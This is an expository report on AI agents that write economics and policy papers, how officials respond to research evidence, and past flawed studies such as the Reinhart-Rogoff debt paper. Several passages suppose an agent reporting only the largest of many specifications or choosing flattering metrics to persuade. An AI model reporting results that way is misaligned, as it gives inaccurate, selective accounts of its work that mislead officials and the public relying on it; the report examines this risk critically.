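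A theory that an agent writes after seeing the results does not raise the chance that the policy works. An official who believes the theory came first will put that chance at 94% when it is really 64%, even though every number in the paper is correct.

In policy research, an agent can easily find a theory to fit its result, because most policies have plausible effects in both directions. If it finds that teenage employment rose after a minimum wage increase, it can write that higher pay attracted more applicants and reduced staff turnover. If employment fell, it can write that employers cut jobs they could no longer afford. Both theories are respectable, and economists have written enough about each for the agent to cite in an introduction.

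*AI-Generated Economics Papers* describes Paperwright, a system built by the economist Jason Furman. Someone types a topic, often a single line, and Claude does everything else. It writes and time-stamps its analysis plan before it has any results, so readers can check whether the plan came first. The system holds back any paper containing a number that cannot be traced to a source.

One of the five papers Furman has posted examines whether data centres raise electricity prices. It covers 182 US counties and finds no detectable change in household prices in the six years after a county's first data centre opened. The main estimate is a fall of 0.4%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, but a more cautious calculation in the same paper is consistent with anything from a fall of roughly 5% to a rise of roughly 4.5%. A county official who read "no detectable change" as "no effect"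 would overlook a possible 4% rise in prices. Furman asks readers to treat the papers as experiments and says nobody has verified or edited them.

### How widely researchers use these tools

Fully autonomous systems are still unusual, and most researchers who use agents probably supervise them to some degree. In *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, Grossmann (2026) recounts how the political scientist Andy Hall used AI to extend one of his own published studies in an hour, then compared the result with an extension done by hand. Cunningham went further and let Claude Code pick a topic, collect the data and write a paper on cannabis legalisation, which took about three and a half hours. He needed his expertise to catch an error in how Claude Code had combined the estimates.

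Anthropic's survey from February and March 2026 suggests that such tools will change some areas of policy research sooner than others. Of those surveyed, 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists used coding agents every week, compared with 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them. Tenured professors, who have more experience of spotting bad analysis, used them at less than half that rate. 70% of respondents were more optimistic about AI helping researchers write publishable papers than about its effect on social science as a whole.

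Authors seldom mention these tools in their papers. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) examined the acknowledgements of all 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading American research network, issued from 2018 to October 2026. The share of papers acknowledging the use of AI rose from zero to about 5%. That is far below the 39% of economists in the survey, but the gap doesn't prove that authors are hiding anything, because the survey attracted people who were curious about AI and papers often appear long after the work behind them.

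Wallsten's study is an example of automated research from an organisation that tries to influence policy. He heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Claude carried out the study under his direction, and ChatGPT ran an independent replication. He discloses this on the first page, so readers can take it into account, but most readers of policy reports don't have this information.

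#### Papers, preprints and submissions

The evidence that AI increases the number of papers is stronger than the evidence that it increases submissions to economics journals. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., *Science*, 2025) looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in papers posted on three large preprint servers, including SSRN, which economists and other social scientists use heavily. It compared each author's output before and after those signs appeared. On SSRN, authors who seemed to have adopted AI then posted over 50% more papers than comparable authors who had not.

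They also found that polished writing had become a worse guide to quality. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among papers with them. Officials therefore have less reason than before to trust a report because it sounds like an expert wrote it.

Their data end in 2024, before coding agents could carry out a whole study, so the growth they measured came mostly from help with writing and similar tasks. In Anthropic's more recent survey, the extra output of coding agent users had not yet appeared in journals. This may be because the agents had been in wide use for only a few months, or because they help more with starting projects than with the final work that journals require.

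### How journals and preprint servers have responded

Most early rules on AI use are about disclosure. Large publishers such as Elsevier and Wiley do not accept AI systems as authors and require authors to declare certain uses of AI. According to Personal Learnings, Cunningham estimates that these two companies publish about 61% of economics journals, so an author banned by both could not publish in most of the field's journals. He argues that publishers may want harsh penalties because they are unlikely to catch authors who break the rules.

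An editor can learn from a declaration that an agent helped, but not how many specifications the agent tried or whether anyone checked its code. Authors who honestly declare a lot of agent use may also look worse than those who declare nothing.

Some editors are trying to detect AI use themselves. Gartenberg, Murray and colleagues, who edit the management journal *Organization Science*, worked on an analysis with help from Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. The journal has also set up an AI task force. But software that examines prose will miss much automated research, because a person could write the text of a paper whose analysis was entirely automated. In Anthropic's survey, 97% of coding agent users had AI write code, while only a third of all AI users had ever asked it to draft prose.

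Preprint servers have less room to be selective because they exist to make papers available quickly. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, one of the largest servers, stopped taking review articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It had been receiving large numbers of these, which are easy to produce with AI. The rule doesn't cover economics, and it wouldn't stop an automated policy evaluation, because that counts as original research.

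Cunningham proposes that journals use language models for a first screening, require authors to submit working code with their papers, and charge higher submission fees. He imagines submissions rising fivefold with no increase in places, so a journal that now accepts 5% of papers would accept 1%. Higher fees would discourage people from submitting hundreds of papers, but would also deter researchers with little money unless journals charged them less. Requiring code would be more useful to governments, because it would let other people test the results. Neither measure would affect a report that an interest group sends straight to a ministry.

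### Which policies end up with evidence

Even if every automated paper were correct, the papers together could mislead governments if agents study some kinds of policy much more than others. Zampa's results suggest one way this could happen. If agents score better in crowded fields and their operators publish or promote the best-scoring papers, the output will lean towards subjects that economists already know well.

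Data availability creates a similar bias. An APE agent that cannot download the data it needs moves to another question, so the project will tend to study policies whose outcomes appear in public statistics. These statistics often cover employment and house prices, but usually not the quality of home care for elderly people. Many poorer countries also publish much less data overall.

Agents also use one method, difference-in-differences, especially often. In *AI One-Shot Papers*, Goldsmith-Pinkham found that nearly 74% of APE papers mention it at least three times, compared with about 35% of NBER working papers. Part of the gap arises because APE produces only policy evaluations, while the NBER also publishes research on subjects such as financial markets and economic theory. But he argues that automated systems also use the method because it looks mechanical, although deciding whether the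 comparison is fair takes careful judgement. The method also needs places that did not adopt the policy, so it suits a law that only some US states passed much better than a national reform.

Suppose a government can fund either a wage subsidy or home visits for isolated pensioners, and both work equally well. AI agents write ten studies of the subsidy using public payroll data, but none of the home visits, because the only records are in social workers' case files. A clearinghouse that requires two credible studies will list the subsidy as effective and leave out the home visits. An official who funds only listed programmes will always choose the subsidy. Reviewers may not find any errors, because all ten studies may be sound.

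Human researchers also use the data they can get and write about subjects that journals favor, so automation might only reinforce an existing imbalance. Zampa measured how well papers scored and did not test whether agents choose more crowded topics than people do.

A preference for familiar subjects could even be helpful. Zampa's measure describes a paper's topic, not whether anyone has evaluated the particular policy. There are thousands of papers on minimum wages, but perhaps none on the increase in a given city. An agent that applies a well-tested method to that increase would give the city new information, even though the topic is well studied. For the many local policies that resemble ones economists have studied elsewhere, such evaluations may be the most valuable thing automated research can offer. It offers much less to a government trying something for the first time.

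Zampa also worries that if universities hire fewer junior researchers because agents can do routine work, fewer people will eventually learn to do the original work that agents do badly. So far there is little sign of such a drop in hiring in economics. Wallsten found that the share of NBER papers thanking a research assistant fell only from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% afterwards. Outside the NBER's series on research methods, the decline was not concentrated where authors reported using AI.

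Governments can counteract some of the bias by choosing the questions themselves. Both APE and Paperwright accept a topic from the user, so a ministry could work through a list of its own unevaluated policies. Where the agent stops for lack of data, the ministry would learn which records it needs to collect or release to make an evaluation possible.

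## Experiments on whether policymakers act on research

A mistaken study can harm policy only if an official believes it and acts on it. Researchers have tested both steps with mayors, civil servants and aid workers, usually by giving some of them one finding and others a different one or none. The results show which features of a study officials notice, and so which defects they would probably miss. They can't show how officials react to a report they know an AI agent wrote, because the studies used were either human work or invented examples.

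### What a finding is worth to a mayor

Brazilian mayors run local schools and health services and collect some taxes, so persuading one mayor can change policy for a whole town. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with the leaders of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

The first measured how much 764 officials, about half of them mayors, wanted research on programmes that support young children's development, and how far it changed their minds. Each official guessed how much such a programme would raise test scores locally. The researchers then offered the result of one randomised trial, revealing only its location and sample size. Two of the trials were small (123 participants in Michigan and 130 in Jamaica) and two were large (1,420 in Colombia and 4,667 across the United States).

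Each official had 100 tickets for a draw to win a trip to the United States, and named the most they would give up to see the research result. A computer then drew a random number. Officials who had offered at least that many tickets gave up only the number drawn and saw the result. Under this rule, nobody gains by overstating or understating what the information is worth to them. The average offer was 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99% of officials offered something.

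The officials paid for results that were already public. Hjort and colleagues suggest that officials may not know where to look for research, may not read the language it is written in, or may struggle with academic writing. The officials were paying for a simple answer in a convenient form, which language models can now supply on request.

Officials offered about 9% more for a large study than for a small one, but no more for a study from Colombia or Jamaica than for an American one. After seeing a result, they revised their guesses, on average, as follows:

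new belief ≈ 0.68 × old belief + 0.32 × study's result

An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read that a trial had found 0.1 would then expect about 0.3. Individuals varied a lot, and 28% did not change their guess.

Larger studies changed officials' beliefs more than smaller ones did, but less than they should have. Under standard assumptions, the weight a reader gives a study, relative to their prior belief, should rise in proportion to its sample size. The Colombian trial was 10.9 times the size of the Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times the relative weight. The national US trial was 37.9 times the size of the Michigan one, and officials gave it 5.4 times the relative weight.

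This affected officials' beliefs because the small trials had found larger effects. Officials were randomly assigned which kind of trial to see first. Those who first saw a small trial ended up expecting a gain of about 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for those who first saw a large one. Officials with higher expectations also offered more for practical advice on setting up a programme. Someone could exploit this by using an agent to run many small studies and publicising the most striking one.

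Hjort and colleagues also showed many officials a second study. Officials gave it a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.37 for the first. That drop is about right, because they were already better informed when they read the second study. If the pattern continued, ten similar studies would reduce the weight on an official's original opinion to about 14%. That would be reasonable if the studies were independent. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the ten would provide less information than three independent studies, and the original opinion should keep about 38% of the weight. The experiment did not test whether officials adjust for correlated errors, which they could do only if they knew the studies had similar origins.

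### A briefing that changed what towns did

The second experiment measured whether mayors acted on research. At a national convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from the 1,818 in their sample, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A Brazilian presenter explained the letters and summarised several randomised trials, giving a main estimate that reminders raise tax compliance by 12%. About 38% of the invited mayors attended.

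Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. Attending the session raised a town's chance of using reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation itself raised use by only about four points.

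The mayors' beliefs had changed too. In towns whose mayors attended, both the mayors and the tax staff gave estimates of the letters' effect that were closer to 12%. An incorrect figure could presumably spread through a town hall in the same way, and a later correction sent to the mayor might never reach the tax office.

Nobody could have checked the trials during a 45-minute session, so the mayors had to trust the presenter and the organisers (the national association of municipalities and researchers from well-known universities). The mayors would probably have responded similarly to wrong numbers from the same people. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. If so, a flawed automated study would be far more dangerous with a respected organisation behind it than as an anonymous paper online.

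The policy in the experiment was also easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor loses little money if they don't work. A briefing on an expensive preschool programme might have changed as many minds but led far fewer mayors to fund the programme.

### Large effects matter more than good methods

Officials could protect themselves from bad research by paying attention to its methods. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) tested whether they do, using an experiment with 1,713 US local government employees in November 2025. Participants compared pairs of invented programmes, such as two ways of reducing evictions, and said which, if either, they would recommend for a pilot or for adoption. A table described each programme under 15 headings, including its results, evaluation method, cost and political support. The researchers varied the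 entries at random to isolate the influence of each one on the recommendations.

| Change in a programme's description | Change in the chance of a recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant | 4.2 |
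| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

A large effect helped a programme about as much when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment. The focus group was a guided discussion among people who had taken part in the programme, so it couldn't show what would have happened without the programme. The study's participants also rated the evaluation as more trustworthy when it reported a large effect, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect.

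This makes specification search more dangerous. An agent that reports the largest of many estimates exaggerates the effect size, the feature that influences officials most, and the halo effect could make its methods look better too. In this experiment, officials could see the weaknesses in a short table. Officials who give little weight to a visible weakness are unlikely to detect a hidden one, such as nine specifications that an agent ran but did not report.

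Successful replications also had little influence, making a recommendation more likely only if they found a larger effect than the original study. This suggests that officials would not require a second successful study unless prompted, so a clearinghouse or a ministry's analysts would have to apply that rule before passing findings on to them.

Wording also made a difference. If a programme cuts evictions from 6% of renters to 4.5%, a report can call that a fall of 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation (in the experiment's fictional city) or 25%. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when the table gave the percentage change than when it gave either of the other two measures. An agent told to write persuasively could report the percentage change without altering any results.

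Fewer than 1% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, only 2.5% of participants held elected office, and their choices had no consequences. In a real decision, a colleague with statistical training might object to the focus group. The format probably mattered too. Brazilian officials gave some weight to sample size when it was one of two facts they had about a study, whereas here it was one of 15. A summary that states a study's main weakness in its first sentence might therefore get a better response than a table of 15 entries.

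#### Twice the impact, a quarter more money

Officials who can tell a large effect from none can still be poor at judging how much a programme is worth. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the highest cost at which they would support hypothetical programmes. The Office of Evaluation Sciences reports in *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* that 192 people from 22 agencies took part. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they improved the ultimate outcome or only an intermediate one.

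Toma and Bell combined these features into one measure of impact. They found that officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, so officials valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much. Some of this weak response may reflect real preferences, since launching any programme can have political value. But officials responded more strongly when the researchers made the comparison easier, so difficulty with the numbers must explain part of the weak response.

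Exaggerated estimates do less damage when officials respond weakly to impact. If officials treat an inflated estimate as they treated these descriptions, an estimate of twice a programme's true impact would raise their valuation of it by about 26%. The same weak response leads them to undervalue exceptional programmes.

Showing two programmes side by side raised the elasticity to 0.59, and a calculator that gave the annual cost per person affected raised it to 0.53. Both aids would help officials use good evidence, but they would also make exaggeration more effective. At an elasticity of 0.59, doubling an impact estimate adds about 50% to the valuation. A ministry that teaches its staff to pay more attention to impact figures therefore has more reason to check them first.

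### Good news and stated uncertainty

Manski's argument about incredible certitude depends on the assumption that officials would decide differently if analysts told them how uncertain a finding was. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested a version of this assumption on 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank.

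Participants first assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results from two further studies and revised their probabilities. The experiment randomly varied whether one of the new results was two percentage points better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

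Participants changed their beliefs more when the new evidence was better than they expected. The odds that they moved more than halfway towards it were about twice as high. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but that result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers and researchers, so having a researcher brief the minister may not remove them.

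Vivalt and Coville then simulated what a typical participant would believe after reading six studies of cash transfers. The participant would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for someone without the biases. The participant would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Overestimating the effect by 0.4 points would seldom change a decision. Overconfidence could do more harm, for the reasons Manski gives.

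More studies do not necessarily correct a reader's tendency to take each result as slightly better than it is. The errors don't average out, and in the simulations the biases persisted even after almost 50 studies. A policy with many mixed results can then look better than one with few. AI agents that produced dozens of honest studies of a fashionable policy might raise officials' opinion of it without finding anything new.

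The Brazilian data cast some doubt on the idea that policymakers in general favour good news. Hjort and colleagues found that officials responded about equally to good and bad news, and did not favour results that confirmed what they already believed. Their test was imprecise for the large trials, but it used real findings, whereas Vivalt and Coville's used invented ones.

Another part of Vivalt and Coville's experiment suggests that stating uncertainty affects decisions. In it, 308 people divided a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Seeing better results for cash transfers raised the share they received by 7.1 percentage points. Seeing wider confidence intervals lowered that share by 8.4 points and raised the share for further research by 5.7 points. Participants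 also made better use of information about precision when they saw sample sizes instead of equivalent confidence intervals, a change that briefing writers could easily make.

That caution depends on the report showing the uncertainty, and a confidence interval from one specification doesn't show whether the other specifications an agent ran gave different results.

### Training officials to judge evidence

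If officials overlook weak methods because nobody has taught them what to look for, training should help. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen tested this in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2021) with deputy ministers in Pakistan, high-ranking officials recruited through a competitive exam. A lottery gave each minister either *Mastering 'Metrics*, a popular introduction to causal methods, or a self-help book. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote graded essays and attended a workshop.

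The training changed which evidence officials wanted. Those who had studied causal methods were willing to spend four times as much public money on a randomised trial, and half as much on data that showed only a correlation. They also did better in research methods and public policy assessments that the training academy ran some months later.

The researchers then asked the officials to choose between treating children for intestinal worms and building school computer labs, a choice the government faced at the time. After an initial choice, everyone read a summary of a randomised study of deworming's long-term benefits and chose again. Among officials trained in causal methods, support for deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The others did not respond to the evidence. To make sure the officials were not just trying to please them, the researchers had suggested choosing the computer labs.

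Training of this kind would make officials more likely to distrust some flawed automated research, such as a paper that compares towns with and without a policy and ignores every other difference between them. But the training also made them much more responsive to a study with a respectable design, and the deworming summary gave them little chance to look for errors. An agent can describe a careful design in correct technical language whether or not its code implements it. The experiment did not test whether trained officials would spot such a mismatch, or notice that a result had been selected from a hundred others.

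### When the result hardly matters

Most of these experiments measured beliefs or stated choices, which may never turn into policy. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) tracked what governments did after running their own trials. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, intended for example to get more people to pay their bills on time. Starting in 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it now used the new version.

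Cities had adopted 27% of the tested messages, and the results made little difference to which ones they adopted. They adopted 25% of the messages that seemed to do worse than the existing approach, 25% of those with positive but insignificant results, and 30% of those with significant positive results. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but that difference was not statistically significant.

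Adoption depended on whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial. When a trial modified an existing letter or email, the city kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases, or 67%. When the trial had created a new message, the city was still using it in 6 of 52 cases, or 12%. The gap also appeared between trials within the same city, and for online messages that cost almost nothing to send. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to organisational inertia. Staff already send an existing letter on a schedule, so changing its wording is easy, but somebody has to take responsibility for a new one. City employees said that getting leaders to treat adoption as a priority would help most, and ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful measures.

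These results support the view that automated research will do little harm. The cities had helped design the trials, tested the messages on their own residents, and cleared the political obstacles in advance. If even that evidence hardly changed what they did, an unsolicited paper by an AI agent should influence them even less. Cities also adopted a quarter of the messages that had seemed to make things worse, so some poor choices happen without a misleading study.

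If the cities had adopted every message that worked, their target outcomes would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but because of the same inertia the actual improvement was about 0.9 points. More and better studies from AI agents would not close that gap unless someone in the city had the time and authority to act on them.

One reason not to rely on inertia for protection is that 73 trials is a small sample, so the estimate of a five-point gap between significant results and the rest is imprecise. The true gap could easily be 20 points.

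Inertia protects some decisions from mistaken findings much less than others. Cities readily changed messages they were already sending, and governments have many other routines in which a new finding could change one detail. For example, the UK's Low Pay Commission recommends new minimum wage rates every year, so it needs no new programme to act on a study. Unlike most city departments, it also has economists who read the evidence closely. Once a mistaken finding has become part of a routine, inertia may help to keep it there.

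### How many bad policies would follow?

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on which experiment is the best guide. In the example of 1,000 policies, an agent that reported the best of ten independent specifications produced 361 false successes instead of 45, or 316 more. Suppose each of these 316 reaches one official and has the same influence as the evidence in one of these experiments.

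| Experiment | Influence of the evidence, in percentage points | Extra useless policies |
|---|---|---|
| US cities: adoption after a significant positive result, compared with a weaker one | 5 | 16 |
| Brazil: adoption after a briefing, compared with no briefing | 10 | 33 |
| US local officials: recommendation after a large effect, compared with none | 28 | 88 |

The last number is probably too high for real decisions, because recommending an invented programme has no real consequences. The first may be too low for officials who haven't run their own trial, because they have less evidence to go on than a city that has just tested a letter on its residents. All three would be lower if most studies never reached an official. Even the lowest could mean a serious effect if one of the 16 policies were a national benefit reform, although none of these experiments involved a decision that large.

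The experiments also leave out opposition and criticism. A mayor at a convention hears one presenter, while a minister planning a benefit reform hears from the treasury, unions, newspapers and rival economists. Any of them might find a mistake in the research, but they might also bring flawed studies of their own.

The evidence that changed real policy in Brazil was also accurate. Researchers can't ethically mislead 900 mayors about a tax policy, so they have to infer the effect of a false briefing from the effect of a true one. They could safely run a smaller test by giving officials two agent-written reports on the same hypothetical policy, one sound and one with a planted error, and telling them about the error before the session ended. If some officials also received the agent's log or an independent reviewer's comments, the test would show whether those safeguards help officials make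 decisions.

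## Flawed studies that reached policy in the past

Governments have cited, and sometimes acted on, studies that turned out to be wrong. The cases in this section show how a flawed study reaches officials, what they use it for, and how long it takes before someone finds the problem. Human researchers produced all of these studies, so the cases aren't evidence of how often AI agents make such mistakes.

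### Tracing research into policy documents

Much of the evidence comes from Overton, an index of policy documents launched in 2019. Its software scans each document for text that looks like a reference, picks out details such as the title and year, and searches a registry of scholarly publications for a match. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 17.5 million documents Overton held in June 2025. Governments had published 86% of them, and most of the rest came from think tanks and international bodies such as the World Bank. Only 7.7% of all the documents contained a scholarly reference that the software could identify.

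Officials may still have used research in the other 92%. The index includes almost anything written mainly for or by policymakers, and many of these documents wouldn't normally have references. The software also can't match a phrase like "research shows" to a study, or match a study that has no entry in the registry. An automated paper posted only on its project's website could influence a report without appearing in these statistics.

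*Science cited in policy documents* (2024) found that only 3.9% of 18 million papers published between 2010 and 2019 were cited in at least one policy document.

Some officials get research second-hand. In a 2021 article in *Science*, Yin and colleagues used Overton to study policy documents from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that the documents drew heavily on recent, peer-reviewed and highly cited work. Most of the direct citations came from international bodies, especially the World Health Organization, while national governments largely cited those bodies' documents. International bodies can filter out weak studies, but if one gets through, many governments may pick it up from the same source.

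Political parties also cite different research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) compared documents from US congressional committees and from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological position. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science when Democrats controlled the committee, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers were cited by both sides, about half the share expected if citations were unrelated to party.

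The gap remains when both sides write about the same policy. In one matched pair of reports on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited papers on who gains and loses from it, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on jobs. The two reports cited 62 papers in total, and only one appeared in both. A flawed paper on job losses might therefore go unchallenged in the reports that rely on it, because the people most motivated to attack it are reading other papers.

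Two further results suggest that automated papers might be slow to appear in official documents. Papers cited by only one party's committees were about eight years old on average, and fewer than 2% were preprints (papers posted before peer review). An eight-year delay would give critics time to find errors. But the most dangerous cases may not follow the average, since a striking result on an urgent question can reach a minister within weeks.

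### What a citation can and can't show

A citation proves that someone involved in writing a document knew of a paper, or at least of its title, but not that the paper changed a decision. The document's author may have chosen the policy first and looked for support afterwards, or cited the paper to criticise it. The author may also not be an official, since much of the congressional material in the Furnas study consists of hearing transcripts and statements prepared by witnesses, who include advocates and lobbyists.

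Policy citations carry some information about influence. *Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) found that data from the Overton citation database matched what UK researchers had told their funders about their policy impact, and that in some disciplines citations correlated with expert panels' assessments of impact. Adie works for Overton, the company that runs the database. These comparisons cover whole bodies of research, however, and judging the influence of a single paper requires working out what officials would have done without it.

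### Retracted papers that officials still cite

When a journal retracts a paper, it formally withdraws it and warns readers not to rely on it. Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023), in *The Spread of Retracted Research into Policy Literature*, found that policy documents had cited 2.3% of retracted papers, fairly close to the 3.9% for papers in general, although the figures come from different samples. Policy documents cited retracted papers approvingly twice as often as critically, and many of the approving citations came after the retraction.

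Medicine has the most developed system for retracting papers, and even there retractions often go unnoticed. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer searched 20,553 guidelines for treating patients and found 107, about one in 200, that cited a paper retracted more than five years earlier. They read a sample of 42 citations made after a retraction, and found that only two were critical and none mentioned the retraction.

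Even a quick retraction can come too late to keep a flawed study out of a policy announcement. On 22 September 2025, the US federal government referred to a trial of the drug leucovorin in an announcement on autism policy. OPEN MINDS's *Journal Retracts Study On Leucovorin As Autism Treatment* reports that the journal retracted the trial four months later, on 29 January 2026, because of errors in the analysis.

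Counts of retractions also leave out most flawed research, because journals retract a paper only after somebody has reported and proved its problems. The counts are even less complete in economics, where many influential findings circulate for years as working papers, which no journal is responsible for withdrawing.

### How much policy research is credible to begin with

Most of the research that policy organisations collect would not justify a decision even if it contained no errors. Spohn and colleagues at Harvard's People Lab classed 72% of the documents they analysed as "suggestive", meaning that the documents used methods, such as focus groups or simple correlations, that can't show whether a programme worked.

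The share of studies that counts as credible depends heavily on how much a reader takes on trust. The usual criteria accept a study if its key assumptions are likely to hold. When Spohn and colleagues required each study to discuss its assumptions explicitly, the share fell from 14% to 2%, and the number of programmes with proven effects fell from 115 to 2.

Their experience is also a warning about automated synthesis. GPT-4o did most of the classification and produced a shortlist of 142 combinations of programme and outcome that seemed effective. After people checked the list by hand, 65 remained. An official using the unchecked list would have relied on one where more than half the entries didn't belong.

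These criteria require a credible study to have a suitable design, plausible assumptions, a large enough sample and a realistic setting. Readers judge all four from the paper's own description of the study. Of the studies below, the criteria would have screened out the one on public debt, because it only compares averages, but passed the one on signing forms, whose data someone had made up.

### Public debt and growth

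In January 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff released *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which compared economic growth in countries with different levels of public debt. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, they reported average growth of 2.8% to 4.1% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was higher. The paper became famous for this apparent sharp drop in growth at 90%.

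*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) recalculated the last figure as 2.2%. The best-known mistake, a spreadsheet formula that stopped too early and left out five countries, lowered the figure by only 0.3 percentage points. Missing years and an unusual way of averaging had a larger effect.

New Zealand shows how those two problems combined. The country had five years of debt above 90% of GDP, and Reinhart and Rogoff left out the first four, when growth was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%. That left only 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. They then averaged across countries, giving each the same weight however many years it contributed. New Zealand's one bad year therefore counted as much as the UK's 19 years of high debt, during which growth averaged 2.4%. With all five years included, New Zealand's average would have been

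(7.7 + 11.9 − 9.9 + 10.8 − 7.6) / 5 ≈ 2.6%

Only seven countries were in the high-debt average, so this change alone would have raised it from about zero to about 1.4%.

Equal weighting is defensible, since 19 consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. But the paper did not explain the choice, and readers could not see how much the results depended on it. The corrected figures still show growth about one percentage point lower when debt is above 90% of GDP than when it is just below. Debt may not cause even that gap, because recessions reduce growth and raise debt at the same time.

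The finding reached politicians almost immediately. Reinhart and Rogoff wrote about it in the *Financial Times* on 28 January 2010, and Reinhart testified to a US Senate committee on 9 February. Later that month George Osborne, then the British opposition's finance spokesman, cited the 90% figure in a lecture as the point where a debt trap becomes an imminent risk, according to Central Banking's *High debt heralds new rate policy*. He became Chancellor of the Exchequer in May and began a programme of spending cuts.

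In the United States, Representative Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan described the paper as "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% harms growth, and cited no other evidence on the question. The House of Representatives passed the plan, but the Senate rejected it. Reinhart and Rogoff later pointed out that they had written about "association", not "causality", as the New Statesman noted. Herndon and colleagues reply that Reinhart and Rogoff assume throughout their analysis that debt slows growth.

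Other economists had tried and failed to reproduce the result because the public data did not show which years and methods the paper had used. On 4 April 2013, Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, and his two co-authors received the working spreadsheet from Reinhart and Rogoff, which let them see the calculation. Their critique was online 11 days later, on 15 April. By then the error had been public for more than three years.

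#### Would governments have cut spending anyway?

Osborne and Ryan would probably have pushed for cuts without the paper. Osborne attacked what he called reckless government borrowing in a speech that the LSE (2008) published more than a year before the paper existed. His 2010 lecture also relied on a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, that persistently high debt would reduce long-term growth (TaxPayers' Alliance, *George Osborne's Mais Lecture*). Ryan had published a plan for deep cuts in 2008. Neither man changed course after the critique appeared, which makes it unlikely that the paper had persuaded them.

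The claim that "Growth in a Time of Debt" mattered a great deal comes largely from opponents of austerity. Herndon and colleagues call it a critical part of the intellectual case for the cuts, and quote Paul Krugman's view that it may have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier economics paper. It is harder to show that the paper changed budgets. It gave supporters of cuts a precise threshold and the backing of two eminent economists, which may have won over undecided legislators or voters. It could have affected how fast or how deeply governments cut without being the reason they did so. Nobody can measure that effect, but even a small change to a budget of hundreds of billions would involve a lot of money.

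The correction has also not reached everyone who uses the paper. Hart (2023), in *The risks of using research based evidence in policymaking*, counted 320 citations of it in Overton, from 94 organisations in 23 countries. One is in an International Monetary Fund report on low-carbon policy in the Middle East and Central Asia, which cites none of the work that disputes the 2010 paper.

### School lunches

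Brian Wansink, a professor at Cornell University, studied how small changes in surroundings affect what people eat. He argued that schools could get children to choose healthier food with changes such as moving fruit to a more visible place or giving vegetables appealing names. In a 2012 paper, he and two colleagues reported that children were far more likely to choose an apple over a cookie if the apple had a sticker of Elmo, the *Sesame Street* character.

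Wansink had an unusually direct route to officials because he had run the part of the US Department of Agriculture that produces national dietary guidelines from 2007 to 2009. The department later funded a centre at Cornell to develop his approach, and built the resulting programme, Smarter Lunchrooms, into its award scheme for healthy schools. Nearly 30,000 American schools reportedly adopted some of the programme's techniques.

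Wansink unintentionally prompted the scrutiny in November 2016, when he wrote a blog post praising a visiting researcher who had kept analysing data from a failed study until she had several publishable papers. Readers recognised this as p-hacking. Three critics, two of them doctoral students, then examined four of those papers and found about 150 inconsistencies.

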